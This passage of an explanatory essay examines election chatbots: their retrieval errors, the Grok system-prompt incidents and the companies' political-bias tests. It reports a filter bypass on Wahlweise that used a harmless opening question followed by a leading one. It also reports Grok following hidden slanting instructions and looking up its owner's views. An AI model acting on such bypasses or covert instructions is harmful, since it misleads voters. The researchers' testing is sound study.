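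This reply is weaker if the voter asks better questions. She can ask for every party's position on rent, with links, and weigh them herself. She can also put the same question to two chatbots, and if they disagree, she knows that at least one made an assumption worth asking about. She learns less if they agree, because the models may have been trained on many of the same web pages. But asking such questions takes some political knowledge, and the people who most need advice are often the least likely to know what to ask.

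### Voters who would otherwise know less

The hardest objection to answer comes from experiments in which chatbots made people better informed. In randomised trials with 2,858 participants in total, Luettgau and colleagues had people research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Each person researched two of four topics, chosen at random, according to the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work. On those topics, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine.

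Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as those who used Google.

A chatbot may even inform voters better than an official text does on its own. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which answers questions from the official voter guide to California's ballot measures of November 2024. They randomly gave voters either BallotBot or a digital version of an ordinary guide. Those with BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, and the less-informed among them found information easier to get.

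For someone who would not have searched or opened a guide, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and no research at all, and the chatbot is clearly better. In Germany, the predicted gains from Gemini's party recommendations were largest for the voters least interested in politics.

Still, these experiments mostly measured factual knowledge, whereas the hidden weighing affects recommendations. A person can learn from a chatbot that crime has fallen without knowing why it recommended Party A. BallotBot also shows that voters can both learn from a chatbot and check what it tells them, since anyone can compare its answers with the official guide.

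The gains may also be smaller for the people who need them most. Researchers asked everyone in these trials to look into a topic, which many voters would not do on their own. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a language model, found that users' engagement and sense of political efficacy matter more for learning than the model's explanations. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a test of a voting advice chatbot, people who used chatbots daily had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never did. Participants estimated their own gains, and regular users may just like chatbots more, but the result gives little reason to expect chatbots to close the gap between informed and uninformed voters.

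None of this helps a voter who has no better adviser. A well-connected person can ask a friend who works in housing policy, while someone without such friends may have only the chatbot. Kurtulmus argues that unequal access to political knowledge leads to unequal political power. Telling people to avoid chatbots until experts can inspect them might worsen that inequality, so opacity is a rather poor reason to tell voters to stay away, though it is a good reason to demand more from the companies.

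### Checking in person and checking by proxy

By Lazar's standard, a "reasonably competent" citizen must be able to determine whether people with power are using it legitimately. She doesn't need to understand every detail of the system or get an explanation of every decision, as long as explanations are available when citizens ask for them. Requiring every citizen to be able to verify every recommendation herself would rule out almost all advice, including a newspaper's. Kurtulmus notes that people can't see for themselves whether their society is just, and have to rely on social scientists and journalists to investigate and publish what they find. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, but would accept "credible substitutes" for reasons and doesn't require that experts be able to dissect every output.

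Elections sometimes have to meet a stricter standard. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens could not check the essential steps of the vote and the count without specialist knowledge. But voters can disregard a chatbot's advice in a way they can't disregard an election result, so for most of what a chatbot does, it seems sufficient for others to check on their behalf.

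A proxy has to be independent of the company and the parties, and it needs enough access to find the cause of a problem. The Dutch data protection authority was independent, but it had only the chatbots' answers, so it could show that they were skewed but not why. Having several proxies that publish their methods also helps, because a citizen who distrusts a state regulator can then compare its findings with those of a university or a newspaper.

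No one else can decide for a voter how important rent should be compared with immigration. An auditor might discover that a chatbot gives rent twice as much weight, but whether that suits the voter depends on what she cares about. She needs either to see the weights and be able to change them, as Wahl-O-Mat users can, or to get the parties' positions without a recommendation. She can leave it to others to check the training data, the ratings and the ranking of web pages, provided that someone outside the company can examine them.

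## wahl.chat and Wahlweise: election chatbots that cite party manifestos

A chatbot can also report the parties' positions without recommending a party, and link each position to its source. Two German tools, wahl.chat and Wahlweise, work roughly like this. Wahlweise appeared before the 2024 state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg, and wahl.chat a few weeks before the federal election of February 2025. Both use retrieval, which gives the model passages from party manifestos to use in its answers. The links help much less when the model has to infer a position than when a manifesto plainly answers the question, and in early 2025 both tools often inferred positions.

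### From a manifesto to a linked answer

One of the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements in 2025 was that people should still be allowed to install heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels such as gas or oil. A voter might ask one of these tools where the liberal FDP stands on this.

The developers have already split each manifesto into passages. Martin Schiele, who runs the Thuringian company AIUI and helped start Wahlweise, says in heise online's *Electorally* that his team divided the manifestos by topic and kept the excerpts short because a model summarising a long text can leave things out.

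Software then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The voter's question gets a list too, and the program looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure is

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q and p are the lists for the question and the passage, q · p multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three invented ones are enough to show the idea. If the question is (2, 1, 0) and a passage about carbon prices for heating fuel is (2, 2, 1), the similarity is 6/(√5 × 3), or about 0.89. A passage about repealing old laws, at (0, 1, 2), gets 1/5 = 0.2, and the search leaves it out.

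The program puts the closest passages into the prompt along with the question and the developers' instructions, the model writes an answer, and the program attaches links to the passages. wahl.chat used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Wahl.chat*, an article by the Technical University of Munich, where three of the five developers studied.

The voter can now open the passage and compare it with the answer. She still doesn't see which passages the search left out, or which assumptions about the FDP led from the passage to the model's conclusion.

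### The FDP and gas boilers

Dormuth and colleagues put this question to wahl.chat in February 2025. It replied that the FDP promotes innovative, climate-friendly heating, stresses openness to different technologies and relies on carbon trading. It added that one could infer from this that the party might oppose new heating systems that run only on fossil fuels. But in its Wahl-O-Mat answers, the FDP had said that such systems should stay legal.

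wahl.chat's description of the party was mostly right. In its manifesto, the FDP wants a rising carbon price to replace energy taxes and encourage people to switch to cleaner fuels. But a party can want fewer gas boilers and still oppose a ban on them. The party drew this distinction in the FDP's *Wahlprüfsteine zur Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), its answers to questions from an umbrella organisation of environmental groups. It wrote that fossil fuels have no endless future in heating, and in the same paragraph asked for "technology openness instead of bans". So wahl.chat took a phrase that the FDP uses against bans and treated it as a sign that the party would oppose fossil heating.

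A paper on construction contains a better passage, in which the FDP (2024) said the law regulating heating systems should expire because emissions trading would make it unnecessary from 2027. A tool that searches only manifestos will not find this paper.

A voter who opened the link could have noticed the problem, since a passage about carbon prices doesn't establish that a party opposes gas boilers. The words "it can be inferred" were also a warning. But when the researchers also asked only whether the FDP agreed or not, wahl.chat answered "No" and then repeated the same explanation word for word, and many readers would have stopped at the "No".

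### Testing 38 statements on five parties

Dormuth and colleagues repeated this for every Wahl-O-Mat statement and five parties: the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the FDP, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the AfD. With two wordings, that makes

38 statements × 5 parties × 2 wordings = 380 questions for each tool.

The first wording offered "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" as possible answers. The second only asked whether the party agreed with the statement or not.

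wahl.chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases, ranging from 21% for the AfD to 32% for the Greens. In 5.5% of cases, or 21 answers, it gave the opposite position. The other deviations had "neutral" on one side, for example where a party had agreed with a statement and wahl.chat could find no clear position.

Wahlweise differed in 54% of cases, which is a bad result given that someone picking "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" at random would differ in about 67%. However, the researchers counted refusals and complaints about missing context as "neutral", and Wahlweise had a filter that blocked some statements, including the one on abortion for all five parties. Some of the 54% therefore comes from cases where Wahlweise didn't give a position.

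The wording strongly affected Wahlweise's answers. Of the 190 combinations of party and statement, 99 moved from "agree" or "neutral" under the first wording to "disagree" under the second, and none moved from "disagree" to anything else. This is probably because the second wording invites a yes or a no, and Wahlweise answered no when it had no passage that supported a yes. For example, the CDU was neutral on restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure. Wahlweise answered under the first wording that the party agreed, on the grounds that its plans for modern working hours implied it might be open to restrictions, and under the second that it disagreed, because nothing indicated that it wanted them.

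Other mistakes are unambiguous. Wahlweise found no clear SPD position on military support for Ukraine, and under the second wording it answered that the party did not agree with continuing it. The SPD, which held the chancellorship, had explicitly promised this support in its manifesto. Either the search missed the passage or the model misread it, and a voter can't tell which from the answer alone. If the search missed the passage, the tool could not link to it, so its links would not help the voter catch the mistake.

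The researchers also deliberately bypassed Wahlweise's filter. They took 54 sensitive terms from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence agency and asked for the parties' stance on each. The filter blocked 43, but it let all 43 through when the researchers first asked a harmless question about education and then asked which party was most likely to share the term's values. In one case, Wahlweise named the FDP as the party closest to a banned right-wing extremist group, citing the "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" of both. Hardly any voter would ask this by accident, but someone could easily post a screenshot of the answer.

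These results cover about one week. The Wahl-O-Mat statements came out on 6 February, and the team had finished the main comparison by 13 February. In spot checks from 18 to 21 February, the team could no longer reproduce some of the results, particularly for wahl.chat. The cause might have been an update or randomness in the model's output.

### When the manifesto and the questionnaire differ

In its announcement of the results, TU Dortmund wrote that the tools' answers sometimes deviate significantly from the party programmes. The SPD's position on Ukraine is a clear case. But the percentages measure deviation from the answers that parties gave to the Wahl-O-Mat, and a manifesto needn't contain those answers. In 2024, Schiele's team tried Wahl-O-Mat questions on the manifestos and didn't always find a concrete answer.

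When a manifesto doesn't settle a question, a tool that is supposed to rely on manifestos should tell the voter so. The study counts that answer as "neutral", and so as a deviation whenever the party had taken a side.

TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) gives the example of the Greens' position on Chinese electric cars. The Greens agreed with the statement that Germany should push for an end to the EU's increased tariffs on these cars. In explaining their answer, however, they complained of unfair competition from China, backed the European Commission in its negotiations, and said tariffs could only be a last resort. wahl.chat first inferred that the party would probably oppose ending the tariffs. Two days later, it answered the same question by noting that the material contained no explicit position.

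The first answer was wrong, but someone who read the Greens' reasons without seeing the word "agree" might well have made the same guess. The second also counts as a deviation, although it was probably the best answer anyone could have given from those passages.

wahl.chat's error rate, meaning the share of its answers that misrepresented a manifesto, is therefore probably somewhere between the 5.5% that reversed the party's position and the full 25%. Finding the exact rate would require reading the manifestos and checking all 380 answers against them.

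It is also unclear which text should count when a party's Wahl-O-Mat answer and its manifesto differ. The Wahl-O-Mat answer responds to the exact question, and the party leadership has authorised it. The manifesto gives more context, including priorities that a one-word answer can't express. A tool could search both and tell the voter where they conflict, since the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers and reasons are public about two weeks before the vote. In the heating case, this would have put the FDP's "agree" next to the passage on carbon prices.

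### How the developers tried to avoid bias

wahl.chat's developers told Euronews (2025) that they instruct the model to avoid judgemental adjectives and to work from sources. They accepted that models partly take on the characteristics of their training data, and said it was very hard to tell whether a given model was more left-wing or right-wing. Their main safeguard was that "you can click directly on the sources".

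Schiele's team worried about the same problem and took a more thorough approach, replacing the party names in the manifestos with aliases so that the model could not tell whose excerpt it was summarising. This is a sensible defence against bias from what the model has already learned about the parties, but it can also hide useful information. A model told that the excerpt came from the SPD might have avoided that mistake, because it has probably learned that the party supports arming Ukraine. The higher deviation rate doesn't prove that the aliases did harm, because Wahlweise also used a different model, Meta's Llama, and a different search.

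Besides reporting what parties wrote, wahl.chat compares their statements with their votes in parliament and uses news sources to assess whether they could keep their promises, according to TUM's *wahl.chat*. According to heise online's *Bundestag election*, these assessments cover a proposal's feasibility and its short-term and long-term effects, and include a conclusion. Anyone can look up the votes, but the assessments are harder to check. A manifesto can't settle whether a tax cut is affordable, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles and how the model weighs them.

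wahl.chat used the AI search company Perplexity for these outside sources. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* explains that Perplexity always shows several sources with its answers. Yet Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found 10 of Perplexity's 30 answers on Germany's electoral process false or misleading, the worst result among the six chatbots tested. wahl.chat used Perplexity for a different purpose, so the figure doesn't apply to wahl.chat, but it shows that an answer can cite several sources and still be wrong.

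wahl.chat has since moved beyond the 2025 election. In its public code, wahl.chat keeps a separate collection of party documents for each election and includes party data for the 2026 votes in Baden-Württemberg and Munich. Outsiders can read this code, including the prompts, and reuse it for non-commercial purposes, which makes the tool far more open than ChatGPT or Gemini. The model underneath it remains OpenAI's. The developers also closed the public copy to further changes on 8 February 2026, a month before both of those votes, so it won't show anything they have altered since. In a separate project, wahl.chat's *wahl-agent*, they have been working on a chatbot that interrupts users to make them think more actively about politics.

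### Giving the model the passage directly

Because Dormuth and colleagues tested complete products, they often could not tell whether the search or the model had caused a mistake. Peters and colleagues removed the search and gave their three models the reasons that parties had supplied to the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, either in clear form or altered in one of five ways:

| What the model received | Average score, German election |
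|---|---|
| The party's clear statement | 97% |
| The same statement among four similar but irrelevant passages | within 1 point of 97% |
| The position of a distant party in its place | within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague version of the statement | 85% |
| The statement plus a conflicting passage | 80% |

The scores combine faithfulness to the passage, freedom from slant and suitable caution. The Dutch scores were higher, but the conditions ranked in the same order of difficulty.

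The third row is the most encouraging result for retrieval. When the researchers gave the models a false position under a party's name, the models reproduced it about as faithfully as a true one, although their training data presumably said something different. So when the text is clear, current models mostly follow it rather than their training. A model would also probably give no warning if a developer loaded the wrong manifesto. Peters and colleagues caution against treating these two rows as evidence of general robustness, because real searches can return passages with several faults at once.

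With no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. Their responses almost always included an acknowledgement that the evidence was missing, but often went on to give an answer drawn from training data. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

This may not deserve a lower score, since a voter who gets an honest warning and a correct position may be better off than one who gets nothing. But she has no passage to check, and she can't tell whether her answer is one of the wrong ones. These elections were close to the end of both models' training data, and the success rate will probably fall as parties change their positions after training ends.

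When passages were vague, the models made the kind of mistake that wahl.chat made about gas boilers. Only 61% of the answers acknowledged the limits of the evidence, and 24% contained a claim that the passage didn't support. The judges rarely saw a model openly use outside knowledge in these cases. Instead, the models seem to have treated vague text as a definite position. This is harder for a voter to notice because the answer cites a real source on the right subject.

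When two passages conflicted, Claude tended to mention both without fully explaining either. In the German test, GPT and Qwen often picked the first passage and ignored the other. Since the first passage usually matched the party's real position, they might have been relying on prior knowledge or favouring whichever passage came first. This preference did not appear in the Dutch test.

### Strong priors and weak ones

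Peters and colleagues suspect that the model's prior assumptions about each party played a role, because the failures depended on the party. When given no relevant passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke than for the other parties, mainly because it answered from memory more often. It may have done so because it had learned strong assumptions about Die Linke's positions.

For newer parties such as Germany's BSW and the Dutch farmers' party BBB, the models typically merged conflicting passages into a single position. The researchers suggest that a model with weak prior knowledge of a party may not detect that something is wrong because it has little to compare the passages with. Replacing party names with neutral labels such as "Party A" slightly improved results on vague passages for most parties, but clearly worsened them for the BSW with GPT and Qwen. The BSW results are less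 certain than the others because the party had given reasons for only 17 of the 38 statements.

This account is plausible but a little too flexible. If strong priors make a model answer too readily and weak priors make it miss contradictions, priors can explain poor results for almost any party. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party are surely prominent in the training data, yet the models also handled contradictions about them badly. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also acknowledge that they inferred the priors from the pattern of failures and did not measure them. A stricter test would first question each model about the parties without giving it documents, record how accurate and how firm its answers were, and then check whether this predicted its mistakes.

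Whatever the explanation, a chatbot that cites its sources can serve one party's voters worse than another's, even when it uses the same search and the same instructions for every party. Users can't see this from the links. Someone has to compare results across parties, as both research teams did.

### Softer words than the party's own

Even with a clear passage, the models tended to tone down strong language. Results for the AfD and Die Linke differed most from those for other parties, and the AfD's results improved most when the researchers removed party names. Parties whose usual tone is closer to a chatbot's, such as the SPD, lost less.

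wahl.chat's instruction to avoid judgemental adjectives might make the flattening worse, if the model also drops adjectives that the party chose itself. Quoting the party directly would be an easy fix.

However, the evidence for softening is the weakest part of the study. Before the test, a language model rewrote the parties' reasons into a standard form, which made them longer and more intense. The judges compared the answers with this rewritten version, so an answer they marked as softened may have been closer to what the party originally wrote. The judges also agreed less on this question than on the others about slant.

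The judges were language models, and no human checked their verdicts. The scoring also gives a small unsupported detail the same weight as an invented central claim. A score of 85% is therefore a poor measure of how badly the remaining answers would mislead a voter. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy because the same judges scored all of them.

### What users wanted from an election chatbot

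*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* describes a study in which researchers at Saarland University had 331 Germans try a voting advice chatbot in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. They built it on GPT-4o without retrieval, so it answered from its training data alone and cited nothing. Nine of the ten users they interviewed afterwards wanted references. One said of the training data, "I don't know what it has been given", and another wanted an independent body to test such chatbots and certify them as neutral.

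People trusted the chatbot despite its lack of references. About 56% of users rated the accuracy of its account of political perspectives at least 6 out of 7, and none of the interviewees could recall a specific mistake. One took its recommendations at face value until the interviewer mentioned that they might be wrong, then remembered that it had kept echoing the interviewee's own opinions. The further right users placed themselves, the more likely they were to think the chatbot was biased. Most participants were young and had used the Wahl-O-Mat before, so they were probably better prepared than the average voter.

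The interviewees liked brevity. One compared the Wahl-O-Mat's results page to "a wall of text", and another had only ever looked at the percentages. This is a problem for a remedy that relies on people reading manifestos. One interviewee said, "if you don't trust the bot, you can read it again", but the FDP answer about gas boilers would have given most readers no reason to distrust it. The Saarland chatbot had no links, so the study couldn't measure how many of those who asked for references would have opened them.

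Developers could make answers easier to check by printing the decisive sentence from the manifesto beside each one, so that nobody has to search a 50-page document for it. They could also label every position that the model inferred. For the FDP, the voter would then have seen a sentence about carbon prices next to the label "inferred", and could have decided whether the party's stated position followed from that sentence.

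## Grok's altered instructions and the companies' own neutrality reports

wahl.chat's developers put their instructions to the model online, and the companies behind general chatbots could do the same. Few of them do. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after a change to them had Grok bringing up South African politics in answers about baseball. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of how neutral their models are. A published prompt reveals one possible cause of a slanted answer, while a neutrality test looks for slant whatever the cause.

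### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network, and told it to share its thinking. Grok's response referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", Czopek (2025) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said the company removed it once users pointed it out.

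In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to stop employees from changing them without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the change got around it.

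The worst incident happened in July, while Grok's prompts were public. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, and xAI temporarily took it offline.

In its apology, xAI blamed a set of instructions separate from the new line. They had come in through "an update to an upstream code path", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The television station KEYT reported that they were active for 16 hours, and one described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this text does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. So anyone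 who checked the public file that day would have found the new line, a plausible culprit, but not the instructions that xAI blamed.

### Rerunning the old prompts

Publication of the prompts still made a useful experiment possible. Reporters at The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

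According to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Averaging the shifts would have hidden much of this movement. For example, if 22 answers had moved one step right, 14 one step left and 5 not at all, the average shift would be 8/41, or about a fifth of a step to the right.

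The reporters also put the same questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, which is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant in the public version. This kind of comparison isn't possible when a chatbot's instructions are secret. It also requires the underlying model to stay the same. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and an old prompt run on the new model won't necessarily reproduce what users read at the time.

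### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

Soon after that release, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a contentious question. Its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the prompt called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". Willison's best guess was that the model searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

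xAI's explanation on 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was much the same. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis". Outsiders could read the fix on GitHub, but the habit itself had come from somewhere in the model's training, and xAI publishes neither the training data nor the ratings used in post-training.

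Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating the GitHub page automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An archived copy of the page from October 2025 shows that the prompts were last changed on 2 September. The prompt in use may not have changed in the following month, or someone may have forgotten to upload a new version. Researchers could run the published prompt through the developer interface and compare the answers with those in the app. A consistent difference would show that something besides the published prompt was affecting the app's answers, but would not identify it.

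Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and apps since August 2024, but omits the descriptions of the model's tools. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Meta. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. His claim is hard to reconcile with xAI's repository, unless he thought it had lapsed or didn't count xAI as a major lab. Publication has not prevented further trouble with Grok. In March 2026, X was investigating a new series of racist posts by the chatbot, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

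### OpenAI's 500 questions

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The questions cover 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral version on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded".

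Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These numbers mean little by themselves, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Comparing results across types of question is more informative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but did worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

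OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Miller's *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only non-woke platform* includes a company statement, apparently OpenAI's reply to xAI, that repeats this figure and adds that the share keeps falling with newer models. But "all responses" includes recipes and computer code, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones. If 0.1% were about politics, it would be 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

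Edwards (2025) argued in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the paper, read closely, is about something other than its stated subject, objectivity. The paper's list of five faults supports his reading, since two concern how the model treats the user's viewpoint and none concerns whether its claims are true. A chatbot could get a party's position on rent wrong and still do well if it described both sides courteously.

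OpenAI left web search out of the test because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a voter who asks about this year's candidates will usually get an answer based on a search. The test also covers only American English. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but these don't show whether they are equally common there.

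### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes a test that compares answers to paired requests from opposite sides of an issue, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and one against it. The test uses 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

The main score is the percentage of pairs in which both sides got similarly helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Anthropic's models did not come first even though Anthropic designed and graded the test, which is mildly reassuring.

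The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair. Anthropic tested Claude with its newest system prompt, to which it had just added instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Anthropic says it used system prompts where they were public, and that these prompts can noticeably affect the result. Because OpenAI had not published its prompt, the test was less like the ChatGPT that people use, and this may have lowered GPT-5's score.

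To find out whether the grader mattered, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. This sounds better than it is, because both graders passed most pairs and would often have agreed by luck. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description, also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

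κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The graders agreed 92% of the time, and κ was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 82% of the time. Their agreement was therefore a little more than half of the way from chance to perfect, which Anthropic reasonably describes as moderate.

The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly better argument, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's judgement seems more sensible, but Llama's low score partly depends on it.

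### One pair about rent control

Suppose a pair of prompts consists of "Argue that cities should cap rent rises" and "Argue that cities should not cap rent rises". The model responds to the first with four paragraphs of evidence about tenants who could stay in their homes, and to the second with three short bullet points about construction.

The grader reads both answers and has three options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The program records the probability the grader gives to each option, say 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. A pair counts as even-handed if the probability of "similarly helpful" is at least 0.5, so this pair fails. If a fuller second answer raised that probability to 0.55, the pair would pass and would count as much as a pair at 0.99.

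Two further scores measure how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. For these, the grader rates each answer separately, and the program averages the two probabilities before applying the same cut-off. If a model writes the essay for rent caps but refuses to write the one against them, the grader might put the probability of a refusal at 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The average is 0.45, so the pair doesn't count as a refusal, even though the model refused one side. The main score should still detect the imbalance, because one answer is plainly better. But a low refusal rate, such as the 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is not by itself evidence of balance.

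Anthropic presents a higher score for opposing views as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%. But the score is also hard to interpret because the top rating on the grader's scale is for an answer so hedged that the reader can hardly find a position in it. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay might not want that.

### Nine topics inside a score of 94%

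Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, which means it failed about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. Those failures might be spread evenly, with one on roughly every second topic. They might also cover all nine tasks on each of nine topics, in which case the model would have the same score but be consistently one-sided on, for example, abortion and gun control. The score also doesn't measure which side got the better answer, so it would be the same whether all 81 failures favoured Democrats or they favoured each side equally.

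Anthropic has published its questions and grading prompts, so anyone can rerun the test and break the results down by topic and direction. A researcher who thinks the questions are badly chosen can add better ones and publish the new scores. This openness is the best argument for Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's paper includes only ten sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, so other researchers can build a similar test but cannot repeat the original.

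Gaps in language coverage are harder to fill. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, a difference that a test only in English would miss. Anthropic concedes that its test focuses on American politics, weights every topic equally regardless of how much voters care about it, and looks at single answers to short requests. The test would therefore miss cases where a model refuses at first but complies after several messages.

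The format also suits a country with two large parties. The fifteen parties in the Dutch parliament would form 105 possible pairs on every topic. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show whether the chatbot could match a voter to a party. It might write equally good essays for the CDA and the PVV and still recommend the PVV to a CDA supporter.

Grok scored 96% in Anthropic's test, a few months after The New York Times found that its answers shifted with each new system prompt. xAI may have changed the prompt in between, but the two results are compatible even if it didn't, because Anthropic mostly asked for arguments on both sides and the Times asked for answers. A chatbot may argue either side well and still favour one when asked for an answer.

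Anthropic has continued the programme. Its *Election safeguards update* of April 2026 describes rewarding balanced answers in training and then also asking for balance in the system prompt of every conversation on its website. The system card (a technical report on a model) that Anthropic released in June 2026 has separate sections on political even-handedness and election integrity. Models change so fast that the 2025 scores are weak evidence about the ones voters use now.

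### No agreed meaning of "neutral"

Anthropic admits that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", and its own definition doesn't suit every question. Two essays can be equally well supported only if the evidence is about equally good on both sides. That may be roughly true for the level of a rent cap, but a model that gave equally strong evidence for and against a vaccine's safety would mislead its readers. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, so someone has to decide which questions are open enough for balance, and people disagree about that along party lines.

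Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and sets out eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, and others to a whole system or to the range of models on offer. The report calls for more research on which of these approaches users value.

Researchers can also measure slant by asking users. Harrison (2025) reports that Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors had people judge models' answers on contentious topics, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This method lets users, rather than the company, decide what counts as slant, and the agreement across parties makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But users can also perceive bias in an accurate answer they dislike,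 and a company that trained its model on such ratings might teach it to avoid unwelcome facts.

Different measures can also rank the same company's models differently. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one commenter reports that GPT-5.6 scored furthest left on a test that makes models agree or disagree with short statements, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-4o was more biased than its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI reasonably objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. A deeper problem, which the commenter raises, is that a model that scored in the exact middle might be either neutral or biased towards the centre.

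### What US agencies may ask of vendors

In the United States, the dispute now extends to government contracts. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

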